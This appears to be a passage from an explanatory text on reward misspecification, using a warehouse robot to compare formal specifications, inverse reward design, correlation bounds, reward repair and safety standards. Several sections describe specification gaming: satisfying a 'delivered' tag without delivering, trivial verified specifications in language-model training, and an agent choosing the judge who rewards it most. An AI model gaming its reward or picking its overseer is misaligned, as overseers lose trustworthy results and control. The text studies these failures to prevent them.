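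## Whether a formal specification says what people meant

Suppose training worked perfectly, and a model checker has confirmed that the warehouse robot satisfies G ¬zone ∧ F delivered with probability 1. A critic can still object that the project has only replaced the gap between what people wanted and the reward with a gap between what they wanted and the formula. Somebody wrote the formula from the same unwritten wishes, and nobody can prove that it matches them, because a proof would need an exact statement of the wishes too.

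A formal specification can still differ from what people meant. The formula may omit or misstate part of the aim, or a label such as "delivered" may become true when no delivery has taken place.

### A tag at the door

The labelling function connects a formula to the world. Its labels are correct by definition in the mathematics, but in a warehouse a program has to infer them from sensor readings and can get them wrong.

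Suppose each parcel carries a radio tag, and "delivered" becomes true when a reader over the delivery bay door detects the tag. The robot reaches the door on its ninth step and the bay on its twelfth. At the door the automaton moves to Delivered, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, whatever the robot does next, provided it stays out of the zone. A robot that carries the parcel into the bay therefore gets the same total as one that leaves the tag at the door and drives off with the parcel. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1, and a model checker would confirm this because it uses the same labels.

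Random sensor errors can also undermine a formula. If the reader misfires on 1 step in 1,000, a misfire is certain over an endless run, so a robot that never moves satisfies "eventually delivered" with probability 1. If the zone sensor gives false alarms at the same rate, every policy violates "always not in the zone" with probability 1, and the formula no longer separates careful robots from careless ones. Discounting helps with the delivery formula. At γ = 0.99, the motionless robot's expected return is only about 0.09, so training would still favour a real delivery, but counting satisfied runs over a whole shift would give the wrong answer.

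A second sensor, such as a scale in the bay, would stop the trick with the tag. Labels such as "a person is nearby" are harder to secure, because a neural network usually computes them from camera images. The network is trained on examples that people marked, so it is a learned stand-in, much like a reward model, and may miss a worker kneeling behind a crate. Engineers can at least test labels separately from the policy, by comparing them with what people see in a sample of runs. But ordinary runs can make the labels look more reliable than they are, since training can lead the robot to the unusual states in which they fail.

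### Missing "always"

Even with perfect labels, somebody has to write the formula correctly. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They tested 57 students from one class and 11 from another, all of whom had taken lectures on LTL, and 29 researchers, mostly in formal methods. The percentages below are the shares of wrong answers.

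| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that an earlier class had got wrong, and the students were supposed to answer without software that checks a formula's meaning. Each researcher also wrote only two formulas. Still, the researchers knew the logic, and the sentences were short and about three coloured lights.

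The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, a designer might want the robot to stop on the next step whenever a person is in the aisle. The correct formula is G(person → X stopped), where G means "always", → means "implies" and X means "on the next step". Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run, so if the aisle is empty then, the robot satisfies it even if it never stops for anyone.

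A reviewer may not notice that a formula is missing "always" in front, because readers tend to supply the word themselves. Several researchers and students who were shown such a formula explained it as if the word were there. The writer and the reviewer could therefore agree on the English sentence while the software applies something much weaker.

About half of the 2021 students also misread "until", accepting runs in which the awaited event never happens. In LTL, "wait until the aisle is clear" requires the aisle to become clear at some point. A robot that waits for ever at a blocked aisle violates this formula, so training would favour a robot that finds some way to clear the aisle. A designer with the students' misconception would expect the waiting robot to satisfy it.

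### Goals against rewards

Temporal logic is a notation for experts, and a simpler kind of goal might be easier to specify correctly. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with people who were not AI experts. In their study, a goal was a list of facts that should hold when the task ends, and a reward was a table of points for taking an action while a fact holds, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase.

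In one study of 30 people recruited online, 21 had never taken a course on AI. Half of the participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car carrying a passenger, and wrote a goal and a reward to produce each behaviour. They got 8 of the 45 goals (18%) and 21 of the 45 rewards (47%) right. The other half read a goal or a reward and picked which of three videos it would produce. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

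The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the video. Participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot put it down at the end, which made the goal unachievable. In a follow-up, the videos marked facts that became false, and five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In another follow-up, 15 people gave points only for facts, not actions, and got 10 of 15 right in each form. Rani and colleagues conclude that people specify goals and rewards about equally well. But participants found goals easier, reported less effort and finished them in little more than half the time, so how easy a specification is to write is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

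The study is small, and it tests only part of the case for formal specifications. It counted a reward as correct if the reward produced the behaviour in the video in the same setting. By that standard the warehouse reward of 20, −1 and −10 is correct, because it sends the robot the long way round in layout A. When Booth and colleagues varied the layout, about half of their experts' rewards failed in at least one version. The goals in the study also could not express order. Participants who listed the suitcase as held and as put down were describing a sequence, which can be written in temporal logic as F(held ∧ F put down).

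### Proofs of the wrong statement

In software verification, a formal check can succeed and mean very little. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes conditions that a function's output must satisfy, and the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them. The condition "ensures true" holds for any program, so the verifier accepts it.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write specifications for existing programs. An answer earned 0.05 points if the software could extract code from it, 0.15 more if the code compiled, 0.30 more if the verifier accepted it, and up to 0.50 more for ruling out wrong outputs. A trivial specification that ruled out no wrong outputs would have earned 0.50, while a serious one that compiled but failed verification earned only 0.20. Because this could teach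 the model to write trivial specifications, *SpecRL* gave them all a reward of 0.

Weaker forms of the fault survive this rule. The specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list might require the result to be at least as large as every element. The verifier accepts this, but a function that returned 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 would also satisfy it. To detect such weak specifications, Huang and colleagues ran each program, altered its outputs and counted how many of the altered outputs the specification rejected. In their dataset, one specification for a function that searches a list for a name rejected only 2 of 8. It constrained the answer "found" but not the answer "not found", so a function that always answers "not found" would satisfy it.

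The altered outputs come from running the program, so this method measures how closely a specification describes the code. If the code has a bug, a specification with a perfect score describes the buggy behavior.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects further cases from research on translating ordinary language into formal statements. In one, a language model was given the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's formal version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing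 that specifications need experts, but the 3ˣ = 5 example is easy to check by hand.

The robot's formulas can be vacuous in the same way. G(alarm → X stopped) is true of every run in which the alarm never sounds, including runs where nobody has connected it.

### When proof becomes cheap

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most projects to use formal methods. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which reports that its language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No person has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trusted program checks every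 step and rejects invalid proofs.

The specifications for this project were unusually easy to get. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude derived them from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. They concern whether a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work found bugs that had escaped detection for years. But "does not crash" means the same for every library, and people can specify it without knowing what a library is for. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass unless a developer had already written an assertion about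 the picture.

In another Anthropic experiment, Claude found more bugs when it was told the intended rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which software runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. When Claude had to infer the rule from the code, it found 8 of the bugs by attempting informal correctness proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found all 21 by attempting proofs and 20 by reviewing the code.

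Newer models infer more of what programmers intended. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models remembered some of these bugs from their training data, but on the nine that no model recalled, the counts still rose from 0 to 1 to 5. So part of the work of specification is getting easier too, at least where the code shows what its programmers intended, but nothing in the warehouse robot's code shows whether the managers wanted the zone empty of robots at night.

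A proved statement needs less human checking when people already agree on what it should say. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that a separate program confirmed that the proved statement matched the one in the main community library of formal mathematics. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Google DeepMind's proof about the encryption code in the messaging app Signal needed specifications that the team and its AI agents drafted together. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents marked 1% of the code base for people to review. For FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a reply, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal statements and the running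 code all match. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that somebody has to check the statements by hand.

### Reading, testing and disputing a formula

Defenders of formal specification can accept all of this and still argue that a gap between intention and formula is easier to work on than a gap between intention and reward. A shift manager who sees "never in the zone" can ask whether that includes nights, when nobody is there. The engineers can then change the formula to G(person → ¬zone), where "person" means that somebody is in the zone. The manager is unlikely to raise that question after seeing −10 in the code. Rani and colleagues' participants did predict the effects of rewards as well as they predicted the effects of goals, but their tasks had only six or seven facts and no chance events.

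People can also test a formula without training anything. Greenman and colleagues showed participants a formula and a specific run and asked whether the run satisfied the formula. Only 4 of the 29 researchers' 116 answers showed a misconception, far fewer than when they wrote formulas. Software could therefore show a manager example runs that satisfy the formula and ask whether any of them is unacceptable. A run in which the robot keeps moving while a person is in the aisle would quickly expose the missing "always". Engineers can also count how often the alarm sounds in the test runs, which would expose the vacuous alarm rule.

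Outsiders can dispute a formal claim in detail. SP1 is software that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. An Ethereum Foundation review of a published verification of SP1 lists what the formal proofs assume and what they establish. Critics can challenge specific items, such as the proofs' reliance on the developers' own translation of the official processor specification.

A formal specification can also be reused across environments. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that learn a reward or a policy from demonstrations, because the result depends on the training environment. Its own method uses demonstrations to learn an automaton that describes the task. In one example, an underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. The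 automaton contains no map, so the software can use it to plan on a different stretch of sea floor. People write the safety rules by hand, and the learning procedure accepts only automata that obey them. The rest of the task is still learned from demonstrations and can misrepresent what the demonstrators wanted.

The warehouse formula likewise covers layouts A and B without change, so a company with fifty warehouses could review it once and use it in all of them. Any mistake in it would then be in all fifty, and each site would still need its own zone map and tag readers, which someone would have to test there.

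### Comfort, fairness and harm

Some aims are hard to formalise in this way. The managers may want the robot to avoid making workers uncomfortable, but comfort has no natural threshold. If the formula requires a distance of at least 1.5 metres, a pass at 1.49 metres violates it and a pass at 1.5 does not, though no worker could tell them apart. Aviation's definition of a near mid-air collision has equally sharp limits. Such a limit works if the people who depend on it accept it as a convention.

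Fairness is vague, and people also disagree about what it requires. Suppose a robot has to pass through one of two work areas 30 times a day, interrupting everyone there each time, with 5 people in one area and 25 in the other. If the passes are split equally, the robot causes 15 × 5 + 15 × 25 = 450 interruptions. If all 30 passes go through the smaller area, there are only 150 interruptions, but the same five people bear all of them. Engineers can specify either rule exactly, but the logic they write it in doesn't determine which rule is fair.

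Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that mathematical formalism cannot by itself resolve this kind of vagueness, and that people have to deliberate about how a system is developed and where it will be used. On this view, whoever chooses 1.5 for the formula is making a decision on the workers' behalf, though the exact notation can make it look like a technical detail.

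*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares misspecified rewards to what economists call incomplete contracts, which don't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete, and law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. A courier's contract may not mention children on the loading dock, but no courier would take that as permission to drive on. An agent that simply optimises its written objective lacks this background, so it has no reason to respect anything the objective omits. A longer formula has the same weakness, because no one can foresee every situation when writing it.

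This argument counts against relying on a formula alone, but an incomplete formula can still be useful, just as people sign incomplete contracts for the clauses they can agree on. G ¬zone does not cover crushed parcels or startled workers, but it excludes one serious failure however people judge comfort or fairness. Designers can combine it with a reward for the rest, or enforce it with a shield. Vague aims such as comfort also have clear cases. Nobody is comfortable when a heavy robot passes 20 centimetres away at full speed, so a formula can forbid that and leave intermediate distances to inspectors and workers' complaints.

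A partial specification can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal methods but has little confidence in the bare claim that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by it. The warehouse engineers could avoid this confusion by publishing the formula with the definition of each label, including that "delivered" means a reading at the door. If the workers later decide that 1.5 metres is too close, the engineers can change that number and recheck the existing logs before they retrain the robot.

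## Methods that treat the written reward as uncertain evidence

No formula will ever capture comfort, fairness and everything else people forgot to list. One line of research accepts this and leaves the true objective unwritten, but treats the reward function as evidence of that objective instead of as its definition. The designer is fallible and chose 20, −1 and −10 with a particular floor plan in mind, so those values are better evidence of what people want in that floor plan than in any other.

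Each method needs a substitute for the missing specification, such as a list of possible objectives or a person with reliable judgement. The method's guarantees hold only if the substitute is sound, so it matters who can check it.

### What a penalty of −10 reveals

In layout A the long way returns 8 and the short cut returns 16 minus the zone penalty, so any penalty above 8 would have sent the robot the long way. The designer's choice of −10 is therefore good evidence that people want the long way in layout A, but it hardly helps distinguish a true penalty of 10 from one of 10,000. The best route in layout B depends on which of these is correct.

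Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment. Let w* be the weights of the true reward, w̃ the weights the designer wrote and M̃ the training environment. The reward of a run is w · φ, a weighted sum of features φ such as the number of steps and zone entries. The likelihood is then

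P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ])

where E averages over the runs that an agent with reward w̃ produces in M̃. The number β says how good the person is at designing rewards, and at β = 0 the person writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true rewards:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

Suppose the true zone penalty is 2, 10 or 100, each equally likely beforehand, and the designer could have written any of the three. Let β = 1, and let the robot always take the best route for the written reward. It takes the short cut if the written penalty is 2, and the long way if it is 10 or 100. If the true penalty is 10, the chance that the designer writes 10 is e⁸/(e⁶ + 2e⁸), or 47%.

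| True penalty | Long way in A | Short cut in A | Chance of writing −10 | Posterior | Short cut in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 47% | 48.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 8 | −84 | 50% | 51.5% | −84 |

In layout B the long way returns 0 whatever the penalty is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior. The short cut could return −84, so the robot takes the long way. Averaging over the posterior leads to the same choice here, but it is equivalent to planning with the average penalty and ignores how uncertain that penalty is.

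Worst-case planning can choose badly if it measures rewards from the wrong reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to each other. If the software scores every option relative to the short cut in layout B, the short cut gets 0 under all three penalties and the long way gets −14, −6 or 84. The worst case for the long way is then −14, so the robot goes through the zone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by measuring against the average features of the training runs. In the warehouse, this would also make the robot choose the long way again.

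### Lava on the map

"Inverse Reward Design" describes experiments in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also has 5% lava, which the designer never considered. Every weight on lava produces the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written reward gives no evidence about which weight the designer would want. A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty goes round the lava.

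Another version simulates reward hacking. Two sensors agree about every square during training, but on the test map one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. The posterior does not determine which sensor the designer was relying on, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors identify.

Those versions give the robot a ready-made signal for lava. In a harder version, the robot sees 50 numbers per square and has no lava detector. The designer either fits a reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, or trains a classifier for dirt, grass and target and assigns points to each class. With the direct fit, a robot using inverse reward design touched lava in about the same share of runs as in the easy versions, and in substantially fewer runs than a robot that took the reward literally. With the classifier, every method touched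 lava much more often, because the classifier has to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target and sometimes picks target.

The robot's caution is indiscriminate, because it avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. A warehouse robot would likewise keep out of a newly opened corridor. They expect that a robot will eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

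The prior is the weak point. If the list of possible penalties had contained only 2 and 10, the worst case for the short cut in layout B would have been 6, and the robot would have taken it. The method can recover only a reward already in the prior, whether somebody listed it individually or it belongs to a general family of rewards. A shift manager could read a list of three penalties and say that 10 is absurdly low, but that is already a step towards writing the objective down. No manager could review the list if each square had 50 unlabelled numbers.

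The method also assumes that the written reward works in the training environment. This assumption is much weaker than assuming the reward works everywhere, but some experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed even in the easier layout.

### Correlation on a reference policy

One can start from existing behaviour instead of a prior. Suppose a worker has been moving the parcels by cart for years, and there are logs of her driving. Her driving is a reference policy.

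Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their aim in familiar behaviour, as higher average speed goes with shorter journeys among human drivers. They define a proxy as r-correlated if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as human driving. On other states and actions, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so their behaviour gives no reason to expect average speed to be a good measure when a car does.

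From the correlation alone they derive a lower bound on how much better a new policy π is than the reference π₀:

(J*(π) − J*(π₀))/σ* ≥ (1/r) × [(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here J and J* are returns scaled to an average reward per step, and σ and σ* are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy strays from the reference. It is the new policy's share of time in each state-action pair divided by the reference's share, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's visits.

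If the robot spends 7% of its time along a wall where the cart driver spent 1%, and otherwise behaves like her, χ² is about 0.36. Suppose r is 0.8 and the robot's proxy return is half a standard deviation higher than hers. The bound is then (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8, so the robot's true return is at least about 0.17 standard deviations higher than hers. If the robot spends 11% of its time along the wall, χ² is about 1 and the bound falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. If the robot takes a route the driver never used, χ² is infinite.

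This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language model developers already limit optimisation with a similar penalty, but theirs uses the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices in each state. The difference matters in long tasks. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its choices, yet takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can support a general bound like theirs. When a chatbot gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty coincide.

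They tested the χ² penalty on five tasks. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
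| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every task. It recovered more than 80% of the gain from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the experimenters used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength. The insulin task treats the patient's health as the true objective and cost as the proxy, the reverse of a task used by Pan and colleagues.

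### Who can measure r

A designer without R* cannot compute the correlation r, but could estimate it by having people score a random sample of the cart driver's actions and comparing their scores with the reward. This requires much less information than the 2ε/(1−γ) bound, because r is an average over behaviour that has already happened, while the bound depends on the largest error anywhere.

A sample that misses rare events can greatly overestimate the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1, and the true reward equals the proxy minus 1,000 points whenever the driver has a near miss with a worker. If that happens on one step in 10,000, the true correlation is only about 0.1. But a sample of 1,000 steps contains no near miss 90% of the time, and in such a sample the correlation is exactly 1, so the designer would conclude that the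 proxy is perfect.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, get more out of the same assumption. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy, find the one that is worst for the current policy, and train the policy to do well under it. If d is the gain in proxy return in standard deviations, the worst case is

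r × d − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − d²)

With the numbers above, this bound is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, slightly better than 0.17. It equals the worst case, so nobody can prove a higher bound from r, d and χ² alone.

On the same five kinds of task, their policies had higher worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and broadly similar true returns. They also found that the earlier method undertrained the neural network that estimates how far a policy has strayed from the reference, so some policies still visited states and actions that the reference never reaches. Longer training reduced this. The worst-case scores exclude runs that reach such states or actions, where the theory gives no guarantee, and the paper reports separately how often this happens.

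Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. This search can't establish how closely the proxy and the true reward are related.

Their variant for rewards that are weighted sums of known features also reports the worst-case weights, so an engineer can see which feature the policy neglects. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that were missing during training.

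### Comparisons that repair a reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the written reward and learns a correction to it. It repeats four steps:

- Train a policy on the current reward.
- Pair its runs with runs of a reference policy.
- Ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
- Fit a correction g(s, a, s′), added to the reward for each transition, so that the corrected reward agrees with the judge.

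Many corrections to the written reward would agree with the judge, so the fit includes two extra terms to narrow the choice. Where the written reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the fit keeps the correction near zero on both. Where the written reward ranks them wrongly, the fit keeps the correction near zero on the better run, so it mostly changes the reward of the worse one. In layout B, the judge would prefer the cart driver's long way to the robot's short cut, and the method would take points off the short cut. Adding points to the long way would also agree with the judge, but it would teach the robot to overvalue whatever the driver does.

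This can save many comparisons when the written reward is nearly right. Suppose there are 100 routes, the reward ranks a bad one first and the best one second, and the reference takes a mediocre one. A single comparison between the bad route and the mediocre one demotes the bad route, and the robot then chooses the best. If the software compared random pairs instead, it would need 50 comparisons on average to reach one that included the bad route.

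The experiments cover four of the same tasks, without the language model. After two rounds of comparisons, the method outperformed every alternative in three tasks and matched learning a reward from scratch in the traffic task. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, a reward learned from scratch still failed after 1,800 comparisons. It gave points for standing on any tomato square, so the robot stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry.

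Software simulated the judge in all of these comparisons, using the true reward. At a minute per comparison, two rounds of the pandemic task would take a human judge about 200 hours, and each comparison would be between whole simulated epidemics. The method can also stop improving too early, because once the policy beats the reference and the reward ranks the pairs correctly, further comparisons change little, even if a much better policy exists.

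The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes a judge who never errs and who ranks runs by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best available one. Such a judge would have to know the best action in every situation. The paper acknowledges that people may not judge whole runs this way, and its experiments ranked runs by total reward instead.

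A judge also has to be independent of the agent. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while they maximise it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to choose and follows the answer. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward asks the mother. A robot that could choose whether the shift manager or the safety inspector reviews its runs would have the same incentive. The repair method reduces this danger by holding the reward fixed while the policy trains, though the judge still sees only what the recording shows.

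### Discounting what people disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning sign. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and collects reward ratings from several annotators. It then chooses actions by the score

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m the spread of the estimates and σ_h the spread of the ratings. The numbers λ, α and β set how strongly disagreement counts. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 8 with spreads of 0.4 and 2 scores 8/7, or about 1.1. An action worth 5 with both spreads at 0.2 scores 2.5 and wins.

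On a 10 × 10 grid with three trap squares that give a misleading reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm. But the three annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one to rate the traps close to their true value, one to find them mildly attractive and one to rate them erratically. Their disagreement therefore marked the traps from the start.

The method can miss errors that all the annotators share. If none of them thinks about crushed parcels, their ratings agree perfectly and the method discounts nothing. The formula can also favor uncertain actions when values are negative. An uncertain action worth −7, with the spreads of the first action above, scores −1 and beats an action worth −3 with no uncertainty. Singha proves the score's good properties only for values of zero or more.

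### Conditional assurance and a check against a formula

| Method | What replaces the specification | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A prior that includes the true reward, and a designer whose reward works in training | Anyone who can read the list of candidates, for the objectives they think of |
| Correlation bounds | A correlation r on a reference policy | People who score a sample of reference behaviour, except for rare events |
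| Reward repair | A reliable judge, with a reference policy to compare against | A second judge who sees the same pairs |
| Uncertainty discounting | Errors in the reward that show up as disagreement | Nobody without the true reward |

With a correlation bound, the warehouse designer could tell the inspector roughly that if the correlation r is at least 0.8 on the cart driver's record, the robot does at least as well as the driver did, on average, by whatever standard people hold. This guarantee covers aims that the formula leaves out. But it only concerns the average, so faster deliveries could make up for more entries into the zone by that standard. The condition on r also depends on the true objective, which the inspector can't look up.

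A check against the formula also depends on conditions, but these concern physical things such as the zone map and the position sensor, and the inspector can test them with a tape measure and a few hundred observed runs. Laidlaw and colleagues object that training under constraints only shifts the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. That is true, but the shift is useful when outsiders can read and test the constraints.

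The two approaches can also be combined. A limit on χ² restricts how often the robot can enter the zone, whatever the true objective is. If the reference driver spends a share p of her time there, the robot's share is at most p + √(χ² × p(1 − p)). If she never enters, the limit is 0, but if she is there for one step in 10,000, the limit at χ² = 0.36 is about 0.6%, some 60 times her own share. An inspector would be unlikely to accept that for a zone full of people. Engineers could keep the robot out with a shield and use the correlation bound for comfort and the other aims that nobody has formalised.

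## Whether to accept the risk in high-stakes uses

Besides a learning curve, the warehouse designer can now show the safety inspector a formula, a shield that stops the robot at the edge of the zone, 300 inspected runs and a comparison with the cart driver's record. None of this rules out harm, because the zone map may be wrong and nobody has written down everything the workers care about. The inspector still has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after all the safeguards, which engineers call the residual risk. Engineers had ways of deciding whether this risk was small enough long before anyone trained a policy.

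### How engineers decide that a risk is small enough

One principle is to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British practice, an employer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a £9,000 gate at the edge of the zone cuts the chance of a serious injury over ten years from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents 0.009 injuries on average, so the company pays £1 million per injury prevented. A second £9,000 gate cuts the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, at £10 million per injury prevented. An inspector would probably insist on the first gate and might let the company leave out the second.

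Another principle is to compare the new system with the existing one. The robot may start work if it is at least as safe as the cart it replaces. This requires a record of the cart's accidents but no agreement on what preventing an injury is worth.

In many industries the developer also has to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The main claim might again be that the robot will enter the zone on fewer than one run in 100,000. It would be supported by narrower claims that the shield blocks every command that would leave the robot unable to stop in time, that the brakes perform as assumed in the shield's design, and that the map matches the floor. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a proof, a brake test or measurements of the floor. A reviewer who doubts the brake test can see which parts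 of the argument depend on it.

All of these methods need a list of harms but not a full statement of the informal objective, so they can be used for learned policies. However, a harm that nobody listed has no risk estimate or baseline, and the safety case doesn't cover it.

### Hazards from a missing specification

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where a driver-assistance system works exactly as designed and still causes a crash. It treats insufficient specification as a source of hazards, alongside insufficient performance. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its terms also describe the warehouse example. The moved shelves in layout B are a triggering condition, the −10 penalty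 is an insufficiency of specification, and driving through the workers is the hazardous behaviour.

The developer has to set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. ISO mentions keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a maximum number of incidents per hour, and an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. It also allows comparison with something drivers already cope with. For example, an unwanted steering correction might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind. The developer then evaluates the risk from known hazardous scenarios and, separately, from unknown ones, and keeps monitoring after release. Under the standard, developers therefore have to look for gaps in the specification but don't have to show that none remain.

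UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), but the first, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a safety case built from claims. According to its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable risk levels, and it sets no requirements for ethical decisions about releasing a product. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that it gives criteria for assessing a safety case without prescribing what one looks like. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different levels of risk, as long as each argued its case well.

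### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal limits on residual risk for systems it classes as high-risk. The text in force, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

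This rules out choosing the standard after seeing the results. But Article 9 lets the provider choose the metric, as long as it is appropriate to the intended purpose. A provider could choose average return as the metric and 7.5 as the threshold, and a robot that crosses the zone on one run in ten would pass with an average of 7.8. A regulator could object that the metric is inappropriate, but would need a statement of what the robot is for that is separate from the metric.

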